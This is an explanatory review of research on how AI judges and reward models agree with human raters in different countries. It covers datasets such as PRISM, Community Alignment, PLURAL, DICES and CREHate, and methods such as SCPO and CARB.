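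The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any. Because the model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context, it tends not to repeat them. For the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o now suggested talking through the task in one answer, spending just five minutes on it in another, and enjoying the conversation in a third. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

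The mix of replies that a dataset offers raters can change how much a judge's agreement appears to differ between countries. Suppose, as an invented example, that raters in country D choose a religious reply 70% of the time when one is offered, and raters in country E do so 30% of the time. On those prompts, a judge that always picks a secular reply will agree with D's raters 30% of the time and E's 70% of the time, a difference of 40 points. Suppose it agrees with raters in both countries 65% of the time on all other prompts. If 15% of the candidate sets contain a religious reply, the overall difference between the countries is 6 points. If 60% do, it is 24 points, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases.

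Which of the two figures is more useful depends on what the judge is for. Ordinary candidate sets give a fair idea of how often the judge will disagree with users when it ranks existing models, because it will be judging the responses those models write. But a developer who wants to train a model to serve people in D needs to know how they would react to answers that current models rarely give.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a model can learn values from PRISM's own responses. They replaced the human choices with those of a GPT-4o judge that always preferred one kind of response, such as the more traditional one, and trained Llama models on the result. Such a consistent rater's preferences should be easy to learn. A win rate of 50% against the original model would mean that training had changed nothing. With direct preference optimization, a common training method, the smaller of two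 Llama models reached 56% for traditional values when trained on PRISM's original responses and 81% when trained on negatively correlated ones. The new negatively correlated sampling method gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model.

The same judge chose the training labels and scored the trained models, so its mistakes can't easily explain the difference between the datasets. The test shows that PRISM's candidate responses differ little on these two dimensions. The PRISM scores of raters who differ strongly on religion or authority may therefore reflect little of that difference.

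### The survey of 15,000 people

Before building their dataset, Zhang and colleagues commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples matched to the national population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, from travel tips to a wedding toast, and chose one of four responses to each. Three responses were hand-picked, with two representing opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

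For this shared-item design, professionals translated the prompts and responses into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, leaving out a few prompts that made no sense abroad, such as one about the American SAT exam. About 1,000 people in each country rated each set. In India, half the respondents read the text in English, so comparing them with the Americans would not involve translation.

The default answer won 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. On the same prompts, a judge that always picked it would agree with raters 26 percentage points less often in India than in the United States. No real judge is that simple, but one that leans towards ordinary chatbot answers would also agree less with raters in India than in the United States.

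Careless clicking alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A random choice among four responses picks the default 25% of the time, so if Indians had the same preferences as Americans, 72% of their choices would have to be random to bring the default's share down to 35%. Translation may account for some of the gap. Llama wrote the default in English, and a phrase that sounds natural to Americans may sound stiff when translated into Hindi.

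Zhang and colleagues report that values varied a great deal within each of the five countries but hardly differed between them. They gave every hand-picked response a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension and averaged the scores of the responses that each person chose. In all five countries, the averages clustered around the balanced middle, with many people on either side. The researchers suggest that this is because their prompts were about everyday matters, whereas the World Values Survey asks about topics such as God, abortion and national pride. This fits Wightman and colleagues' finding that country explains less about basic values than about a fuller set of political and social opinions.

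However, the researchers weakened the analysis by excluding every choice of the default, because including it would often have given people two secular-rational or two self-expression options. The exclusion removed 61% of the American choices but only 35% of the Indian ones, and the countries differed most in how often people chose the default. It also left few choices per person. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. If those prompts were evenly split between the dimensions, a typical American's score on each rests on about three choices. An average of three choices can land far from the middle by luck, so part of the variation within each country is probably noise.

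The same reservations apply to the paper's best-known figure, that the 21 models' English responses match only 41% of human preference scores. The researchers found the lowest score that any model received on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is therefore the share of people whose scores fall in the same region of the value map as the models' scores. It does not measure how often a judge agrees with raters, nor does it show that the other 59% of people rejected the models' answers. Americans picked an ordinary Llama answer more often than the three alternatives combined.

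### Do raters in different countries see the same responses?

For the Community Alignment dataset, a data-labeling company hired a separate group of 3,603 people in the same five countries in 2025. They supplied 233,319 comparisons, a median of 67 each. Each comparison offers four responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. All four come from negatively correlated sampling, except in the opening turn, where one is the default answer.

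The dataset overcomes several of PRISM's problems. The company paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, and the team removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. France, the smallest national group, has 505 people, including 225 in a subset that the researchers balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. With 67 comparisons per person and the same assumptions as before, about 94 raters per country would be enough to detect a 5-point loss. At least 10 people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can estimate the human ceiling.

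The samples still differ from the national populations. Men made up 69% of the Indian group before balancing, and annotators in every country needed some English to follow the instructions and explain their choices. This requirement excluded Italians who speak no English, even though the prompts and responses they would have rated were in Italian.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,146 preset prompts in English and had professionals translate them into the other four languages. They do not state whether annotators in different countries also rated the same responses, so it is unclear whether any items are shared across countries. The dataset has 2,582 prompts with at least 10 raters, more than twice the number of preset prompts, so that total probably counts each language version separately.

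If Llama wrote new responses in each language, the French and American candidates would differ in content and might express different values. In the researchers' tests, models that gave secular-rational and self-expression answers in English sometimes gave more traditional and survival-oriented ones in Hindi. A judge's agreement with raters could then differ between the United States and India because of Llama's Hindi responses. Before assuming that raters in different countries judged the same responses, a researcher would have to translate the response sets back into English and see whether they match. Americans and the Indians who worked in English are the easiest pair to check, because their sets may be word for word the same.

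The preset prompts also avoid some of the topics on which countries are most likely to disagree. The researchers generated them with Llama and told it to leave out politics, human rights, misinformation, and physical and mental health. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but those differ from person to person, as in PRISM, so neither dataset is much help in comparing how Indian and American raters react to the same answer about abortion.

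### What the GPT-4o judge's accuracy measures

Zhang and colleagues report that their GPT-4o judge was 80% to 91% accurate across the five languages, but they measured accuracy against their own labels for hand-picked survey responses, not against the judgments of people in five countries. The judge received a prompt, two responses and a definition of a value dimension, and had to say which response was, for example, more secular-rational. It judged each pair in both orders. When the two verdicts conflicted, the researchers kept the one to which GPT-4o had given the higher probability.

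The test therefore shows how well GPT-4o recognizes values in a text. GPT-4o can correctly call a response traditional without knowing whether a rater in Brazil would choose it. The researchers do not report comparing GPT-4o's own preferences with the choices of each country's respondents. With only 60 prompts, the result of such a comparison would have depended a good deal on which prompts they picked.

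On the survival dimension, the judge was 88% accurate in Hindi and 89% in English, and on the traditional dimension it was 80% accurate in both. It evidently understood short Hindi texts well enough to tell their values apart. But the researchers had chosen responses that differed clearly, and such differences are easier to detect in any language than a slightly rude phrase or a clumsy joke.

### Filling the gaps with synthetic raters

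Agarwal and colleagues argue that both datasets record people's reactions to generic chatbot answers but little about the cultural values behind those reactions. Because hiring enough raters in dozens of countries would be hard, they built their alternative, PLURAL, from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live. A language model then turned each person's answers into realistic prompts, each with one response the person would presumably prefer and one they would presumably reject. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs, all in English.

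National differences survived the conversion fairly well. Among 500 respondents in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, a simple classifier correctly identified a person's country 89% of the time from their survey answers and 78% from the synthetic responses, compared with 20% by chance. This need not contradict the similarity that Zhang and colleagues found, since a classifier can combine small differences on dozens of questions, including ones about religion and family that rarely come up in requests for travel tips.

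PLURAL may be useful for training models, but it can't replace human raters for checking AI judges. None of the survey respondents saw the responses they are recorded as preferring. GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 or DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted what each person would prefer, and the same models wrote both options. If an AI judge agreed with PLURAL's Japanese preferences 85% of the time, that would mainly show that it agrees with those models about what Japanese people want.

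## How well do reward models predict the choices of raters outside the United States?

PRISM contains real choices by people living outside the United States, though few from each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used these choices to test two existing reward models in seven of those countries. The better model matched between 52% and 69% of raters' choices, depending on the country. However, the test ratings probably came from only about ten people per country, and the study gives no figure for Americans.

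### Two reward models in seven countries

The first reward model comes from the open-source OpenAssistant project, dates from 2023 and builds on DeBERTa, a small language model. The second has 8 billion parameters and belongs to Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024.

Oh and colleagues wanted to train a version of each model for each country, so they set aside a random 15% of each country's PRISM participants for testing. They turned these people's slider scores into preference pairs and counted how often a reward model gave the higher score to the response the person had rated higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows results for the two models as released, before any further training.

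| Country | Test pairs | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 | Rough margin for Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 462 | 54.54% | 63.64% | ±8 points |
| South Africa | 281 | 64.06% | 63.35% | ±8 points |
| New Zealand | 359 | 56.55% | 61.56% | ±8 points |
| Australia | 411 | 59.61% | 66.18% | ±8 points |
| Mexico | 122 | 51.64% | 51.64% | ±11 points |
| Israel | 284 | 63.03% | 62.68% | ±9 points |
| Canada | 346 | 60.40% | 68.79% | ±9 points |
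| Mean | | 58.55% | 62.55% | |

The pair counts are inferred from the scores. For example, every single-run result for Mexico is a multiple of 1/122, which implies 122 pairs. The last column is a 95% margin of error. It assumes the test raters were 15% of the PRISM participants living in each country (8 to 13 people) and that ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.05.

The means correspond to kappas of about 0.17 for OpenAssistant and 0.25 for Tülu 3. Both are below the 0.3 to 0.5 that Wong and colleagues consider typical between two people in preference tests. PRISM provides no measure of agreement between human raters to compare them with.

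Oh and colleagues left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they regarded raters there as representing majority opinion. The table therefore shows how much accuracy varies among seven other countries, but not whether it is lower than for American raters. Tülu 3's average of 62.55% might be 10 points below its accuracy on American raters, or slightly above it.

### The Mexican result

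Both models matched 51.64% of the Mexican choices, or 63 of 122 pairs, which is barely better than guessing. The researchers also tested their models on only the pairs that the original OpenAssistant model got wrong. Those results support the count, because each Mexican score is a whole number of pairs out of 59, which is 122 minus 63. The percentage also fits 189 of 366 pairs, but that is probably the same 122 pairs counted three times, since the researchers ran each training setting three times.

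Fifteen percent of PRISM's 67 residents of Mexico is about ten people. With 12 pairs each, the design effect is 1.56 and the margin of error is 11 points, so the models' accuracy among all such raters could be between 41% and 63%. If only five people had supplied the pairs, the margin would be 13 points. Tülu 3's average for the seven countries falls just inside even the narrower range.

The identical scores of two very different models may be a coincidence, since two models that were both guessing would get the same number of the 122 pairs right about one time in 20. The second low score adds less evidence than one from a separate group of raters would, because both models were tested on the choices of the same ten or so people.

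Language is unlikely to be the main reason. Chilean raters also live in a Spanish-speaking country and rated responses in English, but Tülu 3 matched 63.64% of their choices.

### How much of the spread is chance?

Which raters were sampled could also explain the differences among the other countries. A chi-squared test adds up how far each country's score lies from the overall average, relative to its margin of error. If the seven countries differed only by chance, the total would be around 6. With the margins assumed above, it is 6.6 for Tülu 3 and 5.6 for OpenAssistant.

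If every pair were independent, the total for Tülu 3 would be about 13, just enough to be significant at the 5% level, but pairs from the same rater are not independent. The order of the countries also differs between the models. South Africa falls from first with OpenAssistant to fourth with Tülu 3, while Chile rises from sixth to third.

The table therefore doesn't show whether Tülu 3 is equally accurate in all seven countries. Its accuracy could differ by 5 or even 10 points between some of them, since a test with ten raters per country would usually miss differences of that size.

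### Why accuracy is low everywhere

PRISM choices are hard to predict even for a model trained on them. *PEBS* (2026), a study of how to adjust reward models to individual raters, trained a model on 21,474 PRISM pairs from people in all countries and tested it on 278 people it had not seen. The model matched 64.00% of their choices. Tülu 3's 62.55% in Oh and colleagues' test looks good by comparison, though the two tests used different pairs, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

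One reason is probably that many PRISM pairs record very weak preferences. In one example that Oh and colleagues print, a Chilean rater asked why not to cheat in final exams and gave the two responses 94 and 93 out of 100. Kirk and colleagues would have counted this as a tie.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined what a reward model learns from PRISM. They trained copies of a small reward model on 25 overlapping samples of the data, so that each preference pair was in the training data for 20 copies and held out from the other five. They kept all of a person's ratings together when sampling, then measured how well each group of copies predicted each pair and which features of the pair affected the predictions.

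The most important feature was which of PRISM's 21 chatbots had written each response. The copies learned to recognize and favor the style of popular chatbots, which often matched raters' choices. They were less accurate when a rater had chosen a response from an unpopular chatbot, especially on pairs outside their training data. The raters' own characteristics had only a modest effect. The size of the gap on the slider had little effect on predictions for new raters unless it was extreme, so dropping near-ties might raise accuracy less than expected.

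A country's score may depend on which chatbots its raters happened to get and on how many of its pairs come from opening turns, which compared different chatbots.

Verhoeven and colleagues also trained on English-language ratings from Community Alignment, where people with at most a secondary education were much harder to predict. They did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the subjects they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people. The apparent effect of education may therefore come from how the researchers found their raters. Apparent differences between countries in PRISM could have a similar cause, because PRISM recruited in separate studies outside the United States and the United Kingdom.

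### The missing American figure

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) comes closest to a comparison with Americans. Elle tested seven reward models, including the same OpenAssistant model. For each question, Elle converted a model's scores for the available answers into probabilities and compared them with the choices of a group of PRISM participants, such as those from the United States, the United Kingdom or Africa. The result is a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

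Across all participants, the similarity was 0.853 for the OpenAssistant model and ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 among the seven models. It varied more between reward models than between groups of people. But the similarity can't be converted into a share of preference pairs, so it can't fill in the missing American row of the table.

Elle also compared the seven models with answers to American opinion surveys. The models tended to favor the same groups and, on average, were closest to people from the South with less formal education. A single figure for "American raters" would hide such differences, as Homan and colleagues found with safety ratings.

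Filling the gap would take little work. Oh and colleagues needed to hold back 15% of the raters to test the models they trained themselves, but the two original models were probably never trained on PRISM. If so, a researcher could score them on all of its raters, including Americans. The prompts would still differ between countries, so an analysis would have to adjust for topic, the chatbots that wrote the responses and the share of opening turns.

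### How Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization works

Oh and colleagues started from the scores in the table, but they mainly wanted to adapt a reward model to one country with little data. Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), uses a general reward model to determine which of the country's preference pairs to learn from and how much to learn from each.

In the first step, filtering, the general model scores both responses in each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts its score for the response the rater preferred, r(y₊), and its score for the other response, r(y₋), into p, the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice.

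SCPO keeps a pair only if p is below a threshold τ. At the default of 0.5, it keeps only the pairs on which the general model disagrees with the rater. At 0.7, it also keeps those on which the model agrees by a margin of less than about 0.85. The idea is that the model can't learn anything specific to Chile from a pair on which everyone agrees.

The second step gives each remaining pair a weight:

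W = min(exp((r(y₊) − r(y₋)) / β), 1)

The weight W is 1 if the general model agrees with the rater, and it shrinks towards 0 as the disagreement grows, at a rate set by β. SCPO then trains a copy of the general model on the usual penalty for reward models, −log P, multiplied by W. The scores in W come from the original general model and stay fixed.

In one of the paper's examples, an Israeli rater asked how to mow a lawn and preferred a sensible list of steps to a garbled reply. The general model scored the list at 5.79 and the garbled reply at −1.93. It therefore gives the rater's choice a probability of nearly 100%, and the filter drops the pair. In another example, a South African rater asked how many countries use the death penalty and preferred a reply that gave a number to one that called the number hard to pin down. The model scored the preferred reply at −0.06 and the other at 1.02.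 This gives the rater's choice a probability of 25%, so SCPO keeps the pair with a weight of 0.34.

In the third example, a Canadian asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese. They preferred a reply that called the language easier than many people think to one in which the chatbot began, "I am 58". The general model scored the preferred reply −1.5 and the other 4.75. The filter keeps the pair because the disagreement is large, but the pair's weight is only 0.002, so it has almost no influence on training. SCPO therefore learns mostly from mild disagreements.

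Oh and colleagues justify this by arguing that the more sharply a rating contradicts the general model, the more likely it is to be a mistake. That is reasonable when most disagreements come from careless ratings. But if most people in a country strongly rejected a kind of answer that the general model scored highly, SCPO would give those pairs less weight. In the Canadian example, the rater was right and the general model was wrong, but SCPO learns almost nothing from the correction.

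### What the training gained

The next table shows the mean accuracy over the seven countries for the main versions that the researchers compared.

| Training on the country's ratings | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.55% | 62.55% |
| All pairs, equal weight | 62.12% | 62.86% |
| Filtering only | 46.87% | 39.11% |
| Weighting only | 61.13% | 63.01% |
| Filtering and weighting, default settings | 62.72% | 61.36% |
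| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.42% | 61.79% |

Ordinary training on all of a country's pairs raised OpenAssistant's accuracy by 3.6 points, and SCPO with the default settings added another 0.6. Tülu 3 gained 0.3 points from ordinary training and 0.5 from weighting alone, but the full method made it worse. Oh and colleagues suggest that the larger model may overfit when filtering leaves it only about a third of the pairs.

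The tuned settings, τ = 0.7 and β = 1.10, gave OpenAssistant its highest mean accuracy among the values tried on these same test pairs. Choosing settings this way favors those that happen to suit the test raters, so 63.42% is probably too high an estimate for new raters.

The paper's reported gain of up to 7 points over ordinary training comes from Mexico, where OpenAssistant reached 67.65% with SCPO and 60.93% with ordinary training. That is a difference of about 8 of the 122 pairs. The error bars measure how much results varied between three training runs that shuffled the training data differently, not how much they would change with ten other Mexican raters.

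A control experiment gives better evidence for the filter. It kept the same number of pairs and weighted them in the same way, but chose them at random instead of with the general model. Mean accuracy was 60.26% with random selection and 63.73% with SCPO's filter, so the filter picks more useful pairs than chance, at least for OpenAssistant with the tuned threshold.

It is less clear that the models learned anything specific to Mexican raters. Training on some of them raised OpenAssistant's accuracy at predicting other Mexican raters' choices by 9 points, but Tülu 3's by half a point. If Mexican raters had distinctive preferences, both models should have been able to learn some of them. OpenAssistant, the smaller model, may have learned which of PRISM's chatbots people everywhere prefer. A researcher could check by training it on Canadian raters and testing it on Mexican ones. If its accuracy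 rose just as much, the gain would not be specific to Mexico.

Oh and colleagues also tested some of the models on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. They converted the reward scores for the answers into probabilities and measured how similar these were to the national shares, as Elle did with PRISM. They included only countries that the collection covered and where SCPO had done best on PRISM. The average similarity rose from 82.99% to 89.68%, with large gains in Chile, Mexico and Canada and a slight fall in Australia.

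That is a much bigger improvement than on PRISM, but the measure depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will differ greatly from any public whose opinions are divided. Training could therefore raise the measured similarity just by narrowing the gaps between scores, without the model learning which answer Chileans favor.

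### What "true country" preferences are

The researchers report a second accuracy figure for what they call the true country-specific subset of each test set. This subset contains the pairs where the general model gave a higher score to the response the rater did not prefer. It has 59 of the 122 pairs in Mexico and 101 of the 281 in South Africa.

The definition picks out the general model's errors, although the name suggests preferences distinctive of the country. The subset can include careless clicks as well as sensible choices that the model scored too low, such as the Canadian's. It also depends on the model. OpenAssistant contradicts about 41% of the raters' choices on average and Tülu 3 about 37%, so some preferences would count as truly Chilean with one model and not with the other. Oh and colleagues warn that the subset is a measurement convenience and should not be read as a country's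 authentic values.

The original model scores 0% on this subset by definition, so any judgment that training changes there counts as an improvement. A model that learned to reverse all of its original judgments would score 100%. Filtering without weighting pushes models toward such reversals. It raised OpenAssistant's accuracy on the subset to 63% on average but lowered its overall accuracy to 47%, which is below chance.

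For Mexico, after training with SCPO's default settings, OpenAssistant correctly predicted about 32 of the 59 pairs it had previously gotten wrong. It also started getting about 13 wrong out of the 63 it had predicted correctly, for a net gain of around 20 pairs.

### Training on survey answers

PLURAL's synthetic preference pairs are meant to make up for the shortage of raters in most countries. Agarwal and colleagues tested the pairs by using them to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

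The researchers measured the effect using nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, an earlier study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. The models answered 100 dilemmas on each dimension, such as whether to pay bonuses by merit or equally. GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, graded each answer from 1 to 7 on that dimension. The researchers then compared each model's average grades with the target country's GLOBE scores.

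Training a model on PLURAL reduced its average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the model which country the user came from, without this training, reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. For India, training on synthetic data built from invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same amount of PLURAL data. PLURAL's survey answers therefore seem to provide information that a language model's general idea of India does not.

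One weakness of this test is that the grader, GPT-5 Mini, was also one of the three models that wrote PLURAL. The trained models may have learned GPT-5 Mini's version of an Indian or Japanese answer and received higher grades as a result.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the models with human evaluators, so their evaluation doesn't rely on GPT-5 Mini's grades alone. They recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific. For each of ten prompts, participants chose which of two responses was more typical of values commonly held in their country. They preferred the PLURAL model's response to the untrained model's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result was not significantly different from chance. They preferred it to the response of a model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil.

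These percentages probably overstate the difference an ordinary user would notice, because the researchers picked the 36 prompts on which the two models' automatic grades differed most. They also asked evaluators what was typical of the country, not what they would rather receive. A young engineer in Mumbai might recognize a reply about obeying one's elders as typically Indian and still prefer the other one. These percentages therefore can't be compared with the 52% to 69% for reward models, which are based on people's own choices.

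The trained models also remained much more alike than the countries they were supposed to represent, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles in GLOBE. When the researchers trained models to imitate the preferred responses without showing them the rejected ones, the share rose to 30%. Some of the sameness therefore comes from the training method, so better data alone may not be enough.

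### A reward model with American opinions of other countries

An earlier paper, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), examined the simpler question of whether a reward model's scores resemble American opinion. The researchers collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They used the reward model behind Starling, a 2023 chatbot, to score each of 181 countries as an answer to every question. They then averaged each country's rank over all the questions, reversing the order for negative ones.

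The reward model's ranking of countries had a rank correlation of 0.926 with a 2017 Gallup poll and 0.849 with a 2023 one. In these polls, about 1,000 American adults rated 21 countries. Britain, Canada, Japan and France came near the top of both lists, and North Korea came last. Across the full set of countries, the reward model ranked the United States above 99.4% of the others.

The resemblance is striking because the preference data for Starling came from GPT-4's judgments, not from American raters. Yet Ryan and colleagues compared the ranking only with American opinion. People in Britain or Australia would probably also put Canada near the top and North Korea near the bottom, so a high correlation with American opinion doesn't show that the model is closer to Americans than to anyone else. Opinions about countries are also a special case, since few preference pairs ask people to compare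 countries.

The reward model's ranking of countries did not carry over to the Starling chatbot, either. When the researchers ranked the countries by the probability the chatbot assigned to each answer, the result had little in common with the reward model's ranking and closely matched those of other models built on the same base model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that rarely come up during training. A reward model's bias therefore matters most where users' everyday prompts elicit it.

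### Do reward models know about other cultures?

A reward model can fail to predict the choices of raters outside the United States because it hasn't learned the customs or sayings that their prompts refer to. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARB, a benchmark that tests this knowledge in ten languages, including Arabic, Thai, Korean and Spanish. It has 8,576 prompts about everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, such as the meaning of idioms. For each prompt, a model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

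Language models wrote all the responses. A strong model wrote the good response in each set using a reference text about the right culture, and models wrote the bad ones using references that did not match the prompt. Three human annotators checked 200 sets for each culture and agreed on more than 80% of them. The benchmark thus has a correct answer for every prompt, while PRISM records only raters' preferences.

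AI judges took seven of the top ten places. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, chose the right response 76.5% of the time on average, compared with 73.0% for the best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Qwen3 scored 83.4% in German and 69.9% in Arabic, and its English score of 71.5% was near its lowest. The reward model INF-ORM followed the more familiar pattern of scoring higher in English (77.5%) than in Vietnamese (64.3%). The prompts differ between languages, so some of these gaps may come from harder questions.

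Models did well on safety everywhere and worst on values, where results also varied most between cultures. CARB's values prompts come from the World Values Survey and are the closest in the dataset to questions of taste. A reference text can state what most people in a country told the survey, but many residents will disagree, so marking one response as correct makes less sense for these prompts than for an idiom.

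CARB scores also predicted how useful a reward model was for training. Copies of a language model were trained with 17 different reward models, and those trained with higher-scoring reward models did better on other benchmarks of cultural knowledge. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in results, while a general benchmark translated into several languages explained less than 10%. However, GPT-4o graded two of the three cultural tests, and these results don't show that people in those countries preferred the resulting chatbots.

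Another experiment tested whether reward models respond to the culture or only to its name. The researchers took 100 examples each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and changed the central cultural fact in a response but kept the culture's name. In other versions, they kept the fact but removed the name, switched the language or rephrased the sentence. The best models' scores changed most when the fact was wrong. The weaker models reacted more to the other changes, so they could give a high score to a response that mentioned Spain but got a Spanish custom wrong.

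## Do safety ratings differ between countries, and do judges follow one country's ratings?

People in different countries disagree about which English texts are hateful, offensive or unsafe, although the differences among people within one country are much larger. AI judges don't agree most with Americans in every study. GPT-4 matched American labels for hate speech 6 percentage points more often than Singaporean ones, but GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, matched the Singaporean labels slightly more often. A judge's agreement with a country often depends on how strict the raters there are and how well they agree with each other.

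### The American and Indian ratings in DICES

The safety ratings that Homan and colleagues modeled come from DICES, a public dataset that Google researchers and others built to preserve disagreement between raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) draws on 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judged only the chatbot's last reply. They answered up to 24 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and policy violations, such as promoting a brand, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe.

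One part of the dataset, DICES-990, has ratings from 93 people in India and 80 in the United States, each of whom rated some of its 990 conversations. People in both countries rated each conversation (a shared-item design), giving it 60 to 70 ratings in total. The other part, DICES-350, has only American raters, and Pandita and colleagues used it in their simulations.

Aroyo and colleagues' published analysis covers DICES-350, whose raters are better balanced by age and ethnicity but are all American, so it does not compare countries. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found differences between annotations from India and the United States, but gives no figures. Homan and colleagues' models do not include country as a variable, so it remains unclear how much stricter one country's raters are than the other's.

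DICES-990 is large enough for a useful test of an AI judge. The average rater judged about 417 conversations. If a rater's agreement with the judge correlates at 0.05 across conversations, detecting a 5-point loss takes about 77 raters per country. DICES-990 has barely that many Americans, and its total shrinks when the 13 raters the team removed as unreliable are excluded. Strict raters probably push the correlation higher. At 0.20, the data could detect a loss of about 10 points, which would take about 71 raters per country, but not a much smaller loss.

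Safety labels can differ substantially even within one country. In DICES-350, a trust-and-safety expert disagreed with the majority label from American crowdworkers on 34% of conversations. Only the expert saw a problem in 30% of conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. A judge could therefore agree closely with the expert and still agree poorly with the crowd.

### A 2024 test of GPT-4

In 2024, researchers had GPT-4 analyze each conversation in DICES-350 and rate its safety, then correlated its ratings with the share of human raters who had called the conversation unsafe. *DIASAFETY-CC*, by Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, quotes the correlation as 0.59 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for the median human rater. GPT-4 was closer to the average than a typical rater was, much as it had been on MT-Bench.

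The result is now mainly of historical interest, and it is not evidence about other countries, because every rater lived in the United States. The researchers used DICES-990, which includes Indian raters, only to refine GPT-4's prompt.

DICES-350 was too small even to show whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups of Americans than with others. The researchers compared ten groups defined by race and gender, and no group's correlation with GPT-4 stood out from those of randomly chosen groups of the same size. But for a group as small as the Latina raters, chance alone could put the correlation anywhere between 0.44 and 0.64.

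### How much of a rating depends on the country?

Davani and colleagues ran a study whose size was better suited to comparing countries. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 40 English social media comments each, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. All participants reported a high level of English.

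The average rating, on a scale starting at 0, was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the group of East Asian countries that includes China. The difference was significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and the regional differences persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and socio-economic status. The differences were smaller, but still present, among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language.

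A participant's country explained only 2.9% of the variance in ratings and the region another 0.7%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. The ratings have a standard deviation of roughly 1.35 points, so two people would typically differ by about a point in their general strictness, and two countries by about a quarter of a point. Country explained more of the variance in Wightman and colleagues' study, but they averaged each person's answers over dozens of survey questions, which removes much of the noise in individual answers.

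To explain the individual differences, Davani and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about moral values. People who cared more than their compatriots about avoiding harm to others gave higher offensiveness ratings, by 0.14 for each point on the questionnaire's scale. The country's average on this value had no significant effect, and the researchers conclude that individual values matter more than national ones. The data support this only weakly, because the estimated effect of the national average was almost twice as large, at 0.27, and is imprecise with only 21 countries.

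Davani and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool that measures how toxic a comment is. It is a classifier rather than a prompted language model, but it does the same job as an AI judge here. Its scores correlated most strongly with majority votes in Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with those in Oceania and East Asia. The low correlation with North Americans worried the researchers because they assume that most websites using the English version are North American.

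One likely reason is that raters in some regions seldom rate anything offensive. If nearly all of a region's votes are "not offensive", there is little variation for the tool's scores to match. Another explanation, from Davani and colleagues, is that many of the crowdworkers who label such data live in the Global South.

### Five countries label the same posts

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 online posts that allows a direct comparison of judges with national rater pools. Five people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa and Singapore labeled every post as hate or not hate, and the majority decided that country's label. Raters had to be nationals who lived in the country and had spent most of their lives there. Of the posts, 980 came from an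 older, largely North American collection. The researchers gathered the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 for each country except the United States, by searching for slurs and group names that local people had suggested.

The five countries' labels matched on 56.2% of the posts. One post complained that Malays had a "holier than thou" attitude. Most Australian and British raters called it hate, but most raters in Singapore, where Malays are one of the main ethnic groups, did not. Two of the researchers examined 400 posts on which countries disagreed and found that sarcasm was the most common source of disagreement, followed by personal bias on divisive topics.

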